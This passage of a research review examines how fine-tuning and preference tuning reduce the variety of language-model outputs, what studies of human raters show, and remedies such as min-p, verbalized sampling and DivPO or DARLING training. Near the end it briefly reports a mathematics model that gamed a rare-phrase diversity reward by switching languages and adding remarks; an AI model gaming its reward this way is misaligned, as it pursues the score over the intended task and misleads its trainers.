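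Even when variety does fall, the drop can be small. On most of these tasks, the tuned models gave the equivalent of 1.3 to 1.6 effectively different correct answers, compared with about 1.7 for the base model. But where a model still makes mistakes, variety makes repeated attempts more useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. On HumanEval's programming problems, Instruct solved fewer than Think on the first attempt (81% against 88%) but more within 16 attempts (98% against 96%).

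The trade-off was sharpest for stories, which have no correct answer. Sixteen stories from the base model had the variety of 6.9 completely different ones, while sixteen from either tuned line had the variety of about 2.6. Yet a language model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the variety but won only about half of their comparisons. The judge compared two stories at a time, so it could not penalise a story for resembling previous winners. A tuned model is probably better for someone who wants one story, but someone who asked for sixteen would soon notice the repetition.

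In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that variety has little practical value unless the outputs are good enough to use. They gave models 108 descriptions of program inputs and, for each one, let them write any program that accepts the described input. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two valid programs counted as different if their results differed on any test input.

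Valid programs were less varied after preference tuning than after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, but preference tuning made so many more programs valid that the combined score for quality and variety rose. For example, suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 work and all 8 differ, while a tuned model writes 32 programs that all work, but only 16 are distinct. The tuned model has produced twice as many distinct working programs, even though half of its programs are repeats.

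One of the paper's two scores for code treats a pair of programs as different if one is valid and the other is broken. A model that always wrote the same program, but broke it half the time, would therefore score 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other score avoids this flaw by dividing the number of different valid programs by the total number of programs.

Shypula and colleagues score a pair of stories by multiplying the difference between them by the quality of each, as judged by a language model. As in Olmo 3, preference tuning sharply reduced the difference between stories, but it raised this score. Because quality enters the product twice, doubling it offsets a fall in variety to a quarter of the original level. That weighting may suit someone who is collecting ideas from a model, but it penalizes lost variety too little if the concern is that thousands of people will each receive a good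 story that is much like everyone else's.

### What base models already favour

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that SFT narrows a model by bringing out habits it already had, rather than by teaching it new ones. They first gave the 100 open-ended queries from *Artificial Hivemind* to checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, another open model family, and measured the average similarity among 50 answers to each query.

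| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that answers have already converged after SFT and that later stages add little. This describes Olmo 3 better than Tülu 3. The Tülu models' scores after SFT are close to the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas, so they are weak evidence of convergence. DPO then removed about a third of the remaining distance between the Tülu models' answers, compared with about 15% for Olmo 3. However, the queries with the most uniform answers after SFT were mostly the same ones after the later stages, with rank correlations of at least 0.87, so later training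 seems to strengthen an existing pattern.

To see what SFT contributes, Fortier and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [something]". None of the 30 concerned the five test topics or used the comparisons that models usually make for them, so they taught the format without supplying the answers. The model still showed clear favourites for most topics. They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. In some runs it was the model's favourite, and in others it was an implausible one about food, such as time as a sandwich. The table shows how often the favourite appeared in 100 attempts when training updated all of the model's weights.

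| Topic and favourite | Format only | Favourite added once | Food metaphor added once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

One example raised the river metaphor from 57% to 90%, but the model never produced any of the food metaphors. The main experiments, which instead trained a small set of added weights, gave similar results. In those experiments, the researchers also added the metaphor that had been sixth most common, and it reached only 1% to 12%.

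Fortier and colleagues infer that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. This is too strong, because in their own repetition test the model learned the implausible metaphor for time after five to seven copies. They reply that even a single copy is a generous test, since models converge on many answers that never appear in their SFT data. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the weaker claim that SFT reinforces likely answers much more easily than unlikely ones.

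The last column shows that after the model was trained on one food metaphor per topic, its favourites became less common for all five topics, falling from 43% to 26% on average. Fortier and colleagues doubt that more diverse SFT data would directly solve the problem, but these figures suggest that an odd example can make a favourite less common even if the model never copies the example. Some of the drop could be chance variation between training runs. In the main experiments, the average fell only from 39% to 32%.

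The researchers also tested three base models without training them further. When they prompted the models with a plain opening, "Here is a metaphor about time", the continuations were varied and often messy. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of cases, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. Answers on the other topics converged less, and the most common comparison for hope made up only about a third of answers.

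A list of three well-known metaphors had a similar effect, but this may not reveal much about the model's own tendencies, because a list of clichés makes another cliché a natural continuation. When the list contained less conventional examples, the share of answers using the river metaphor fell from 82% to 27%, and most answers used one of 26 less common comparisons. The friendly opening has a related problem, because Qwen3's base version may have already learned some of an assistant's habits. Fortier and colleagues suggest that it may have seen many examples of instructions and answers during pretraining.

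Even so, the base-model tests are compatible with the large loss at SFT in Olmo 3. A base model's answers to a prompt mix many kinds of text, each of which may have its own favourites. If D is the kind of text, the entropy for a given prompt splits as it did in the four-user example, with D in place of X:

H(Y) = I(Y;D) + H(Y|D)

Supervised fine-tuning makes nearly every answer an assistant's reply, which removes most of the variety that comes from producing different kinds of text. For example, a base model might be equally likely to answer a request for a metaphor with a greeting card, a poem, a lecture or an assistant's reply, and each kind of text might use a different metaphor 85% of the time. Each of those four metaphors would then appear in at least 21% of all answers. If training left only the assistant's replies, one metaphor would appear in 85% of answers, so the model would lose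 most of its variety without having learned a new metaphor.

Tuning can still change which answer a model gives most often. The base version of Olmo 3 used the thief most often, but the sample answers Fortier and colleagues print from its tuned versions all use a river. Something similar might explain why Claude's default page style moved from purple to cream, though nobody has tested this.

### Models that vary too much

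The experiments on Olmo 3 and on metaphors do not compare models with people, so they can't show how much variety a model ought to have. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares them using a collision ratio, which is the chance that two of a model's answers match divided by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's (collapse), and a ratio below 1 means they are more varied (over-dispersion).

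Four small models, with two to four billion parameters, answered questions from three large opinion surveys in the role of a given demographic group. Before SFT, three of them had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After SFT on about 3,000 or more real answers, all four had median ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer answers could move the ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B, which started closest to 1, rose to 2.2 on one survey before more data brought it back down.

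For programming problems, the paper compared the structure of the models' programs with that of programs people had submitted successfully. The two Qwen models started out more varied than people and the two Gemma models less varied, with median ratios of model to human variety from 0.74 to 1.64. SFT on the human programs moved all four ratios towards 1. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety could come from incorrect programs, since the measure included any program the software could parse, whether or not it solved the problem.

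SFT therefore has no built-in tendency to narrow a model. Given enough examples, it moves the model towards the variety in its data, whether that data comes from thousands of survey respondents or from two similar language models. The one metaphor about a sandwich had so little effect on Llama partly because a single example barely changes the distribution the model is learning to match.

The paper supports this with a proof that the two matching probabilities differ by at most √KL(p ‖ q), where p is the distribution of people's answers and q is the model's. A divergence of 0.01 limits the difference to 0.1, which is informative for a survey question with a few options. But divergence adds up over the tokens of a longer answer, so the bound is of little use for stories or page designs. At 0.01 per token, a 100-token answer has a total divergence of 1, and the limit is then also 1, which any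 two probabilities satisfy.

A model can also match people's level of variety without matching their answers. If 70% of people agree with a statement and 30% disagree, a model that agrees 30% of the time and disagrees 70% of the time has a collision ratio of exactly 1.

### From small open models to frontier models

Preference tuning can make any two outputs more alike and still increase the number of different outputs worth using, so Karouzos and Shypula can both be right about the same model. Results also depend on whether variety is measured in predicted tokens or in whole outputs. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured each training step in a controlled setup and found that SFT and reward-based tuning affect these two kinds of variety differently.

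Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to draw SFT data from more sources, while Fortier and colleagues doubt that this would do much about tendencies from pretraining. The Olmo 3 results partly support both views. Training on different data changed when the two model lines lost variety, but they ended at similar levels, 38% and 34%. Two lines are too few to establish a shared lower limit, especially since one started from a checkpoint of the other. A better test would train the same base model several times on full-sized datasets that differ only in how many sources wrote the answers.

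Companies rarely release checkpoints from between the training stages of their frontier models, so outsiders usually cannot repeat these experiments on them. Companies also keep the details of training secret, which may be a bigger obstacle to generalising the results to frontier models than size is. Those details seem to matter more than size, at least up to 70 billion parameters. In Fortier's results, the small and large Olmo models follow similar paths, as do the small and large Tülu models, but the two families differ from each other. Kirk and colleagues also found similar trends across five sizes of an older model family.

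The experiments can therefore show which mechanisms are possible in a frontier model, but not how much variety each stage removes. Reinforcement learning is the hardest stage to extrapolate from. Its effect on small models ranged from a slight gain in variety to a large loss, depending on the starting model, the task and the reward. Olmo 3's developers also used only about 105,000 prompts for it.

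## What studies of human raters show

The mathematics of preference tuning does not establish whether raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better, or how much users differ in what they want. The evidence that users differ is much stronger than the evidence that raters prefer familiar text.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang and colleagues base their typicality-bias hypothesis on findings from psychology. One is that people come to like things they have encountered often (the mere-exposure effect). Another is that people tend to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process (processing fluency). Either tendency could lead a rater to choose the more conventional of two equally good answers.

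Their main test used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, and measured how typical each answer was by its average log-probability per token under a base model. The more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful, and did so about 59% of the time when the gap in typicality was one standard deviation. The estimates of α (the strength of the bias) given earlier, 0.57 and 0.65, come from these pairs and have standard errors of about 0.07. Using all 28,283 pairs and controlling for correctness gave slightly lower estimates of 0.46 to 0.49.

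They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and counted how often the preferred answer was the more probable one. The paper summarises the results as 4 to 12 percentage points above chance, but the plotted rates range from 51.6% to 61.7%, depending on the dataset and the base model. OpenAI's collection of human judgments on summaries has the lowest rates, at 51.6% to 56.4%. Sampling error can move such a rate by about two points, so the bottom of that range is compatible with no bias. GPT-4 labelled another of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so the results for that dataset aren't direct evidence about human psychology. This second test also didn't match the answers on correctness, so the preferred answers may simply be better, and better answers may be more probable.

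Two equally correct answers can also differ in quality, since one may be clearer, more complete or closer to what the user asked. Low probability can be a sign of garbled text, which raters are right to mark down.

Length is another possible explanation. The opening words of a text are usually the hardest to predict, and they make up more of the average in a short text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) ran into this problem in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* when they scored stories without their prompts. The one-word completion "Silence" came out as extremely improbable per token, so they put the prompt in front of each story and also controlled for length. Zhang and colleagues did not include length in their regression. If raters prefer longer answers, and longer answers score as more typical, α would be positive even if raters did not care about familiarity.

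Length is hard to separate from quality. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people preferred the output designed to be better 66.9% of the time, but that output was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs. The researchers had returning raters judge the pairs again with the lengths reversed. Even this did not isolate a bias towards length, because a longer output may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting an output to change its length may also change its quality.

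AI raters supply much of the data for preference tuning, so their preferences matter too. Nik Khah and Bahreini had seven checkpoints from two small model families choose between stories. When asked which story was better, judges from one family slightly favored the more predictable one, by about 2.5 percentage points on an average pair before post-training. Judges from the other family slightly favored the less predictable story or showed no preference. Post-training made the models' own stories more predictable but barely changed their preferences as judges. However, with only ten prompts, the study could have missed a shift of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. A more serious problem was that one judge, when asked which story was more creative, preferred a story's words in scrambled order to the story itself 87% of the time.

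People plausibly have a modest typicality bias, but the published estimates probably overstate it. A better test would show raters the same content in two forms of equal length, one conventional and one unusual.

### How often raters disagree

Most preference datasets have too few judgments per answer to show whether people disagree. If a population splits 60–40 over two answers, three randomly chosen raters will still all agree 28% of the time.

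Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgments per item for Infinity-Chat, the dataset behind *Artificial Hivemind*. For 50 open-ended queries, people rated 15 answers each on a scale from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. Others compared ten pairs of answers per query, choosing between five options from "much better" to "much worse", which gave another 12,500 judgments. The 2,296 raters spoke English as their first language and came mostly from the United States, Britain and Canada. They often disagreed, so the entropy of their judgments skewed high, and for some pairs their choices were spread almost evenly over all five options.

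Jiang and colleagues report that the scores of reward models and model judges correlate less with human ratings when people disagree. Across all 750 answers, six reward models' scores had an average correlation of 0.33 with the mean human rating. For the 60 answers whose human ratings had the highest entropy, the correlation was 0.18. They found a similar drop when they looked only at answers of similar quality.

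These drops are weaker evidence than they look because the mean human ratings vary less among the selected answers. When ratings of an answer are widely spread, their mean usually falls near the middle of the scale, and answers selected for similar quality have similar means by design. If the spread of these means halves, a correlation of 0.33 falls to about 0.17 even when the reward model is just as accurate as before. The result also depends on how one measures disagreement. When Jiang and colleagues instead selected the 90 answers with the most raters outside the largest group, the reward models' correlation rose to 0.38.

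Across all 500 pairs, five of the six reward models correlated at 0.25 or less with people's average preference, and one at only 0.05. The average log-probability of an answer, which measures little more than fluency, did better than that with nearly every language model tested. Reward models seem to be poor guides to what people want from open-ended answers, whether or not people agree.

Jiang and colleagues use mean ratings for comparison because they want a reward model to recognise that two answers can be equally good overall, rather than rank one above the other. But two answers with the same mean may not be equally good for a particular person. Suppose that all 25 raters give a plain page design 3 out of 5, while 13 give a bold design 5 and the other 12 give it 1. The means are 3.00 and 3.08, so a model given only the means would treat the designs as nearly equal. Giving the bold design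 to the 13 people who love it and the plain one to everyone else would raise the average rating to 4.04, but this requires knowing who prefers which design, and the means don't contain that information.

Infinity-Chat keeps the individual ratings, but with only about 14 judgments per person on average, it can't separate stable tastes from indecision.

### Who prefers what

PRISM, an earlier dataset, has more ratings from each person. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and surveyed their backgrounds and values. Each person then held about six conversations with language models, some about topics they considered important or controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers told the models to use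 no more than 50 words, to limit the influence of length on the ratings. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and links every rating to a participant's profile.

In the survey, nearly everyone wanted models to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. People disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, which scored 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

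The ranking of the models depended on who was rating them. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama-7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven places among those in Africa. Participants chose their own topics, so some of these shifts could come from what they asked about. But preferences still differed within groups of people who had asked essentially the same thing, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists.

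In the US sample, no model was participants' top choice most of the time. The most popular one ranked first 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, well above the 25% expected by chance. Participants who ranked it second may still have been satisfied, and the figure also reflects variation in the quality of individual answers, so it doesn't mean that 55% of Americans need a different model.

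Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues also simulated letting different groups of raters pick one model for everyone. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction across the whole US sample was higher than when a representative group of 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a larger and more recent study, found that preferences among models varied more with age than with ethnicity or politics. In the study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models in conversations of at least three turns. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Such shifts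 in rank can overstate differences in preference, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly the best overall and ranked first among older people in both countries.

Pooling votes hides such differences between groups. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined votes from LMArena, a public site where users compare models. In the pooled votes, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone ranked first. When they split the votes by the language of the prompt and maximised the win rate in the worst-served group, the best choice was a mixture of four models.

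People who share an age group or language still differ in taste, and a study that reports only group averages can't show by how much. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found clear differences between individual raters who compared scientific texts with versions improved by a language model. On average, raters preferred the improved versions, especially for clarity and excitement. But when they judged trustworthiness and authenticity, some clearly favoured the human originals and others strongly favoured the model's versions.

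People with unusual tastes are also harder to model. According to *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), algorithms that predict individual annotators' judgments do better for people who agree with other annotators. More annotations from a person made no significant difference. The study is correlational, but it suggests that rewards learned for each user may work least well for the people whom a shared reward already fits poorly.

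### When all the options are alike

Raters can express a preference only if the replies they see differ in the relevant way. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want a reply that draws on their faith. If all four replies are secular, that person has to pick a secular one, and the dataset contains no record of their preference for a faith-based reply.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference in their rewards. Suppose that a reply's reward includes a term w·s, where s is how religious the reply is and w is how much the rater values that. This term contributes w·(s₁ − s₂) to the difference. If the two replies in every pair are equally religious, the contribution is always zero, and w can't be estimated from any number of comparisons.

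Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, examined how often this happens. With the polling company YouGov, they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four replies to everyday chatbot requests: two that expressed opposite values, a balanced one, and a default reply from Llama 3.3. Most sets of replies varied along one of two dimensions from research on global values: secular versus traditional values, or self-expression versus economic and physical security ("survival").

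People's choices varied widely in every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all their replies leaned towards secular and self-expression values. By the researchers' measure, these replies covered only 41% of people's preferences.

That figure counts people as covered if they scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring models on both dimensions. Most people's scores were near the middle, so many of the other 59% probably wanted more balanced replies than the models gave, rather than traditional ones. The main analysis also excluded every case in which someone chose the default Llama reply, so it can't show how many people are happy with what models already produce.

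When models generated four replies independently, on average only 15% of sets contained at least one traditional reply, and 30% contained at least one survival-oriented reply. Raising the temperature did not reliably increase these shares. They rose to 60% and 53% when the researchers instead told the models to write four replies together that represented diverse values, so the models could evidently write such replies but rarely did so by default.

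They then tested what a model could learn from each kind of set. GPT-4o, simulating a rater who always prefers one value, labelled replies to the prompts in PRISM. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 different models, hardly moved towards the preferred value and beat the untuned model only about half the time. Models fine-tuned on replies that one model had written to be diverse won around 70% to 90% of the time. Because the raters were simulated, the experiment shows what a model can learn from a dataset, not what people want. It also shows that recruiting more varied raters is not enough if the answers they compare are too similar. There is a hint of the same problem in PRISM, where participants gave more similar scores to two replies from one model than to replies from different models.

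Zhang, Milli and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For the opening message of each conversation, annotators chose among three replies written to differ and one default reply. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, up from 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can therefore compare different people's choices on the same prompt and check whether each person's choices follow a pattern.

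*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a follow-up that used these data, tested whether raters reward agreement with the user and found no consistent tendency in the US subset. When the user had made an invalid factual claim, raters favoured the more agreeable reply in 29.3% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.2%. When the user had expressed a debatable view of themselves, raters favoured the less agreeable reply more often, by 34.5% to 20.2%. Raters' preference for agreement depends on the situation, and the same could be true of their preference for familiar text.

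### What a rating of one answer leaves out

In all of these studies, raters judged one answer or compared a few, without seeing what other users received. A rater can notice that a business's page is dull but can't tell whether many other businesses have the same page.

More raters or more careful ones would not solve this. If raters give a conventional layout 4.2 out of 5 and nine other layouts 4.0 each, choosing the highest-rated layout means using the conventional one for everyone. A lender might accept a layout rated 4.0 to avoid looking like every competitor, but the disadvantage of looking alike depends on how many others use the same layout, which a rating of a single page can't reflect.

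Repeated exposure might also change what people like. The raters of scientific texts mentioned limited variation in word choice and sentence length as signs that a language model had helped write a text. They still preferred the improved versions on average, but they were judging individual texts. Someone who prefers the improved version of every abstract may not enjoy a journal in which all the abstracts read that way. To find out, researchers would have to ask people to choose between whole collections of outputs.

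## Trials of ways to restore variety

If rating answers one at a time can't reward variety, variety has to come from another source. Users can change how a model samples or reword their requests, companies can add instructions to prompts inside their products, and developers can change how they train the model.

### Changing how a model samples

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, but this makes unsuitable tokens more likely as well as good alternatives. Suppose a model gives "river" a probability of 0.79, "weaver" 0.20, and each of 10,000 unsuitable tokens one in a million. At T = 1, it picks an unsuitable token 1% of the time. At T = 2, "weaver" goes from a quarter as likely as "river" to half as likely, but the model picks an unsuitable token 88% of the time.

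Min-p, a sampling method that Nguyen and colleagues introduced, removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.1, only "river" and "weaver" remain in the example, and T = 2 then gives them probabilities of 67% and 33%. The cutoff rises with the top token's probability. If that probability is 0.95 at T = 1, the cutoff is 0.095, and no other token can reach it. Min-p makes high temperatures safer, but by itself it only removes options, and it removes the most when one token is already far more likely than the rest.

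Jiang and colleagues tested min-p at a temperature of 2.0 and a fraction of 0.1. Fewer pairs of answers had an extreme similarity, above 0.9, but 81% of pairs still exceeded 0.7 and 61.2% exceeded 0.8. The 79% they reported for ordinary sampling is the share of answer sets whose average similarity exceeds 0.8, not the share of pairs, so the difference between 79% and 61.2% doesn't measure the effect of min-p.

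Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that min-p raises diversity at all, so they think this result is weak evidence about sampling in general. They cite a reanalysis, also led by Schaeffer, of human ratings released by min-p's developers. According to the reanalysis, the original evaluation left out a third of the scores, used unsound statistical tests, and misdescribed the annotators' comments, which favoured an ordinary sampler more often than min-p. The developers then ran a second human study and concluded that it confirmed min-p's advantage, but the reanalysis found no advantage there either. This doesn't prove that min-p has no advantage, but one would want better evidence for it before treating its failure as a failure of sampling in general.

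An earlier version of *Artificial Hivemind* concluded from the min-p result that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampler's failure can't show that prompts would also fail or that training would succeed. In the current version, Jiang and colleagues call decoding an important part of the solution and add training as another, because users should not have to choose and configure a sampling method.

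### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which users can try by changing only their prompt. One of their prompts reads: "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities. Tell me a joke about coffee." In their example, five ordinary requests all produced the same joke, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. The new prompt produced five different jokes, with stated probabilities from 0.07 to 0.18.

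Zhang and colleagues' explanation assumes a model that tuning has sharpened, partly through typicality bias, until it always gives the most likely response to a prompt. Such a model would answer a request for a joke with the most familiar one. If the prompt asks for five jokes, the most likely response is a list, and because lists of jokes rarely contain repeats, even this completely collapsed model would return several different jokes. If the prompt also asks for probabilities, they argue, the most likely response is a distribution that resembles the one the model learned in pretraining.

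The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a list of answers with probabilities reflects the pretraining distribution. A model writes the probabilities as ordinary text, and the mathematics of preference tuning doesn't make them match the base model's. The main evidence comes from asking models to name US states. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a public pretraining dataset (a KL divergence of 0.12), whereas direct requests kept producing California and Texas. But a model may just have learned which states people mention most, and there is no comparable list of possible stories.

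The method increased variety. The table shows the average embedding distance, as a percentage, between 30 answers to the same request, averaged over several models from 2025.

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list without probabilities produced 59% to 89% of the gain, depending on the task. Human raters scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and for jokes they also saw most of the improvement from the list alone. For stories, the list barely changed their scores (2.74 to 2.76), but adding probabilities raised them to 3.06. The probabilities seem to help with longer writing, even if not for the reason proposed in the theory.

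A language model acting as judge scored the basic version's outputs 4.3 points lower than ordinary ones for two smaller models and 2.7 points lower for two larger ones, on a scale where poems typically scored in the 60s. Two more elaborate versions, one that has the model reason first and one that asks for further batches in the same conversation, avoided most or all of this drop. With the larger models, both scored higher than ordinary prompts.

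Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems from checkpoints of Tülu 3, the open model family that Fortier and colleagues used. The base model scored 45.4. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. With verbalized sampling it stayed around 30, so the finished model kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety instead of a quarter. This is good evidence that tuned models can still produce many of the answers they rarely give. The results fit less well with the claim that typicality bias is the main cause of collapse, because with ordinary prompts more than half of the variety was lost during SFT, before preference tuning began.

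None of this shows that different users would receive different jokes. Suppose six users each made one request and the model gave them all the same five jokes. Only 17% of the pairs among those 30 jokes would be identical, so the diversity score would be high even though every user had the same list. A product could avoid this by showing each user one joke, drawn according to the stated probabilities. With the five probabilities in the coffee example, two users would get the same joke about 22% of the time.

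Zhang and colleagues had models play someone being urged to donate to a charity, and compared the amounts they gave with those in real conversations. Verbalized sampling brought the distribution of donations closer to the human one. GPT-4.1 with verbalized sampling came about as close as a small model fine-tuned on the real conversations.

### Asking for something less obvious

Rewording the request is easier still. Schaeffer and colleagues took "Write a metaphor about" a topic and tested five variations, which they chose in advance:

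- asking for a "creative" metaphor
- asking for an original, memorable one without clichés
- suggesting an unexpected domain as inspiration
- telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery
- telling it to work out what most language models would write, then do something else.

The researchers used the same twelve topics and fifteen models as in their earlier metaphor experiment, and collected 50 responses each time. All five variations usually raised the embedding measures of variety, and the poet variation did best. Effective rank, a measure that estimates how many independent directions the embeddings vary in, rose from 17.4 to 28.9 within a single model's responses and from 43.7 to 120.2 when the researchers pooled all the models. Longer responses don't explain the gains, because the variation with the largest gain produced the shortest responses.

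Different models' responses did not clearly become less alike. When the researchers averaged each model's responses and compared the averages, the gains in variety were weaker, and on one measure they disappeared. A user who rewords a request should get more variety from one model, but consulting a second model may add little more than it did before.

It is also unclear how many new ideas the rewordings produced. A language model labelled the core idea of each response. Among responses that it could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Meanwhile, the share of responses that the labeller couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality, so their data don't show whether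 these responses contain the most original metaphors in the set or are muddled.

### Rewarding answers for being different

Developers who train with DPO often have a model write several answers, then use the highest-scoring one as the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer. *Diverse Preference Optimization* proposes a method called DivPO, which changes how they choose the pair:

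1. The model writes a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers near the top of the range of scores form one group, and answers near the bottom form another. A setting, ρ, determines how much of the range each group covers.
3. The most unusual answer in the top group becomes the preferred one, and the most ordinary answer in the bottom group becomes the rejected one.
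4. DPO trains on this pair in the usual way.

If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, an unusual story that scores 7.2 can be the preferred answer over a conventional one that scores 10. An answer can count as unusual if the model assigns it a low probability, if it uses rare words, or if a language model rates it as unusual.

In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated fictional people, each with a first name, a city and an occupation. Across 10,000 outputs, the number of different names, cities and occupations averaged 8.5% of the number of valid outputs after DPO and 54.1% after DivPO. The paper calls this a 45.6% increase, but 45.6 is the difference in percentage points, and the share rose more than sixfold. However, the experiment used the same single prompt for training and testing.

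In the second experiment, which used many prompts, models listed five words for a story with a given title. At ρ = 30%, the DivPO model's lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than the DPO model's, but their average reward was 6.4% lower. When the original Llama model expanded the lists into one-paragraph stories, the stories from DivPO lists contained only 15% more distinct words, with a reward 2.3% lower. Most of the gain in variety was lost when the lists became stories, and counting words may overstate what remained.

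*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that rewards answers for both their quality and their difference from one another. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a classifier labels each pair as the same or different in meaning. Each answer's difference score is the share of the other answers that it differs from, and its reward is this score multiplied by its quality score. Suppose the model wrote four jokes about programming, and two relied on the same pun on "bug". Each of those two would differ from two of the other three jokes and keep two-thirds of its quality score, while the remaining two jokes would keep all of theirs.

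An answer's reward falls as the answer becomes more common. Suppose there are only two kinds of answer, with qualities of 1.0 and 0.8. If the better kind makes up a share p of a large group, its reward is 1 − p and the other kind's is 0.8p. The two rewards are equal at p = 0.56, so, leaving the KL penalty aside, training pushes the model towards a nearly even split. Starting from equal odds, ordinary preference tuning at β = 0.1 would raise the better kind's share to 88%.

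Li and colleagues compared their method with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that, in this comparison, rewarded only quality. The win rates are adjusted for answer length and come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Llama model and training | Distinct answers per prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
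| 8 billion, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| 8 billion, DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| 8 billion, quality × difference | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| 70 billion parameters, before training | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| 70 billion, quality only | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| 70 billion, quality × difference | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Both quality and variety were higher than with GRPO, but part of the quality gain came from another change. Li and colleagues also stopped dividing rewards by their spread within each group, a division that can magnify noise. GRPO with that change alone reached a win rate of 52.6% on the smaller model, so rewarding difference added only 2.6 points, but it accounted for nearly all of the extra variety. The variety scores may slightly overstate the improvement, because the classifiers in the reward and the benchmark were trained on the same human judgments.

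The method may have done worse than GRPO on a set of hard prompts, where the smaller model's win rate was 31.1%, compared with 33.9% for GRPO, though the margins of error overlap. In competition mathematics, it raised the average score of a model with four billion parameters from 23.4% to 26.9% on the first attempt, and from 53.4% to 61.0% within 128 attempts.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured variety. When they rewarded unusual four-word phrases instead of different meanings, the mathematics model learned to earn the reward by switching languages or adding remarks about the problem's difficulty. Its first-attempt score fell below GRPO's.

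GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward in a way that follows directly from the formula for the optimum. Equally good answers keep the odds they had in the reference model, so a rare one stays rare. Their method, called MARA, sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as an anchor, z, the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. Every answer y above the threshold then receives the reward

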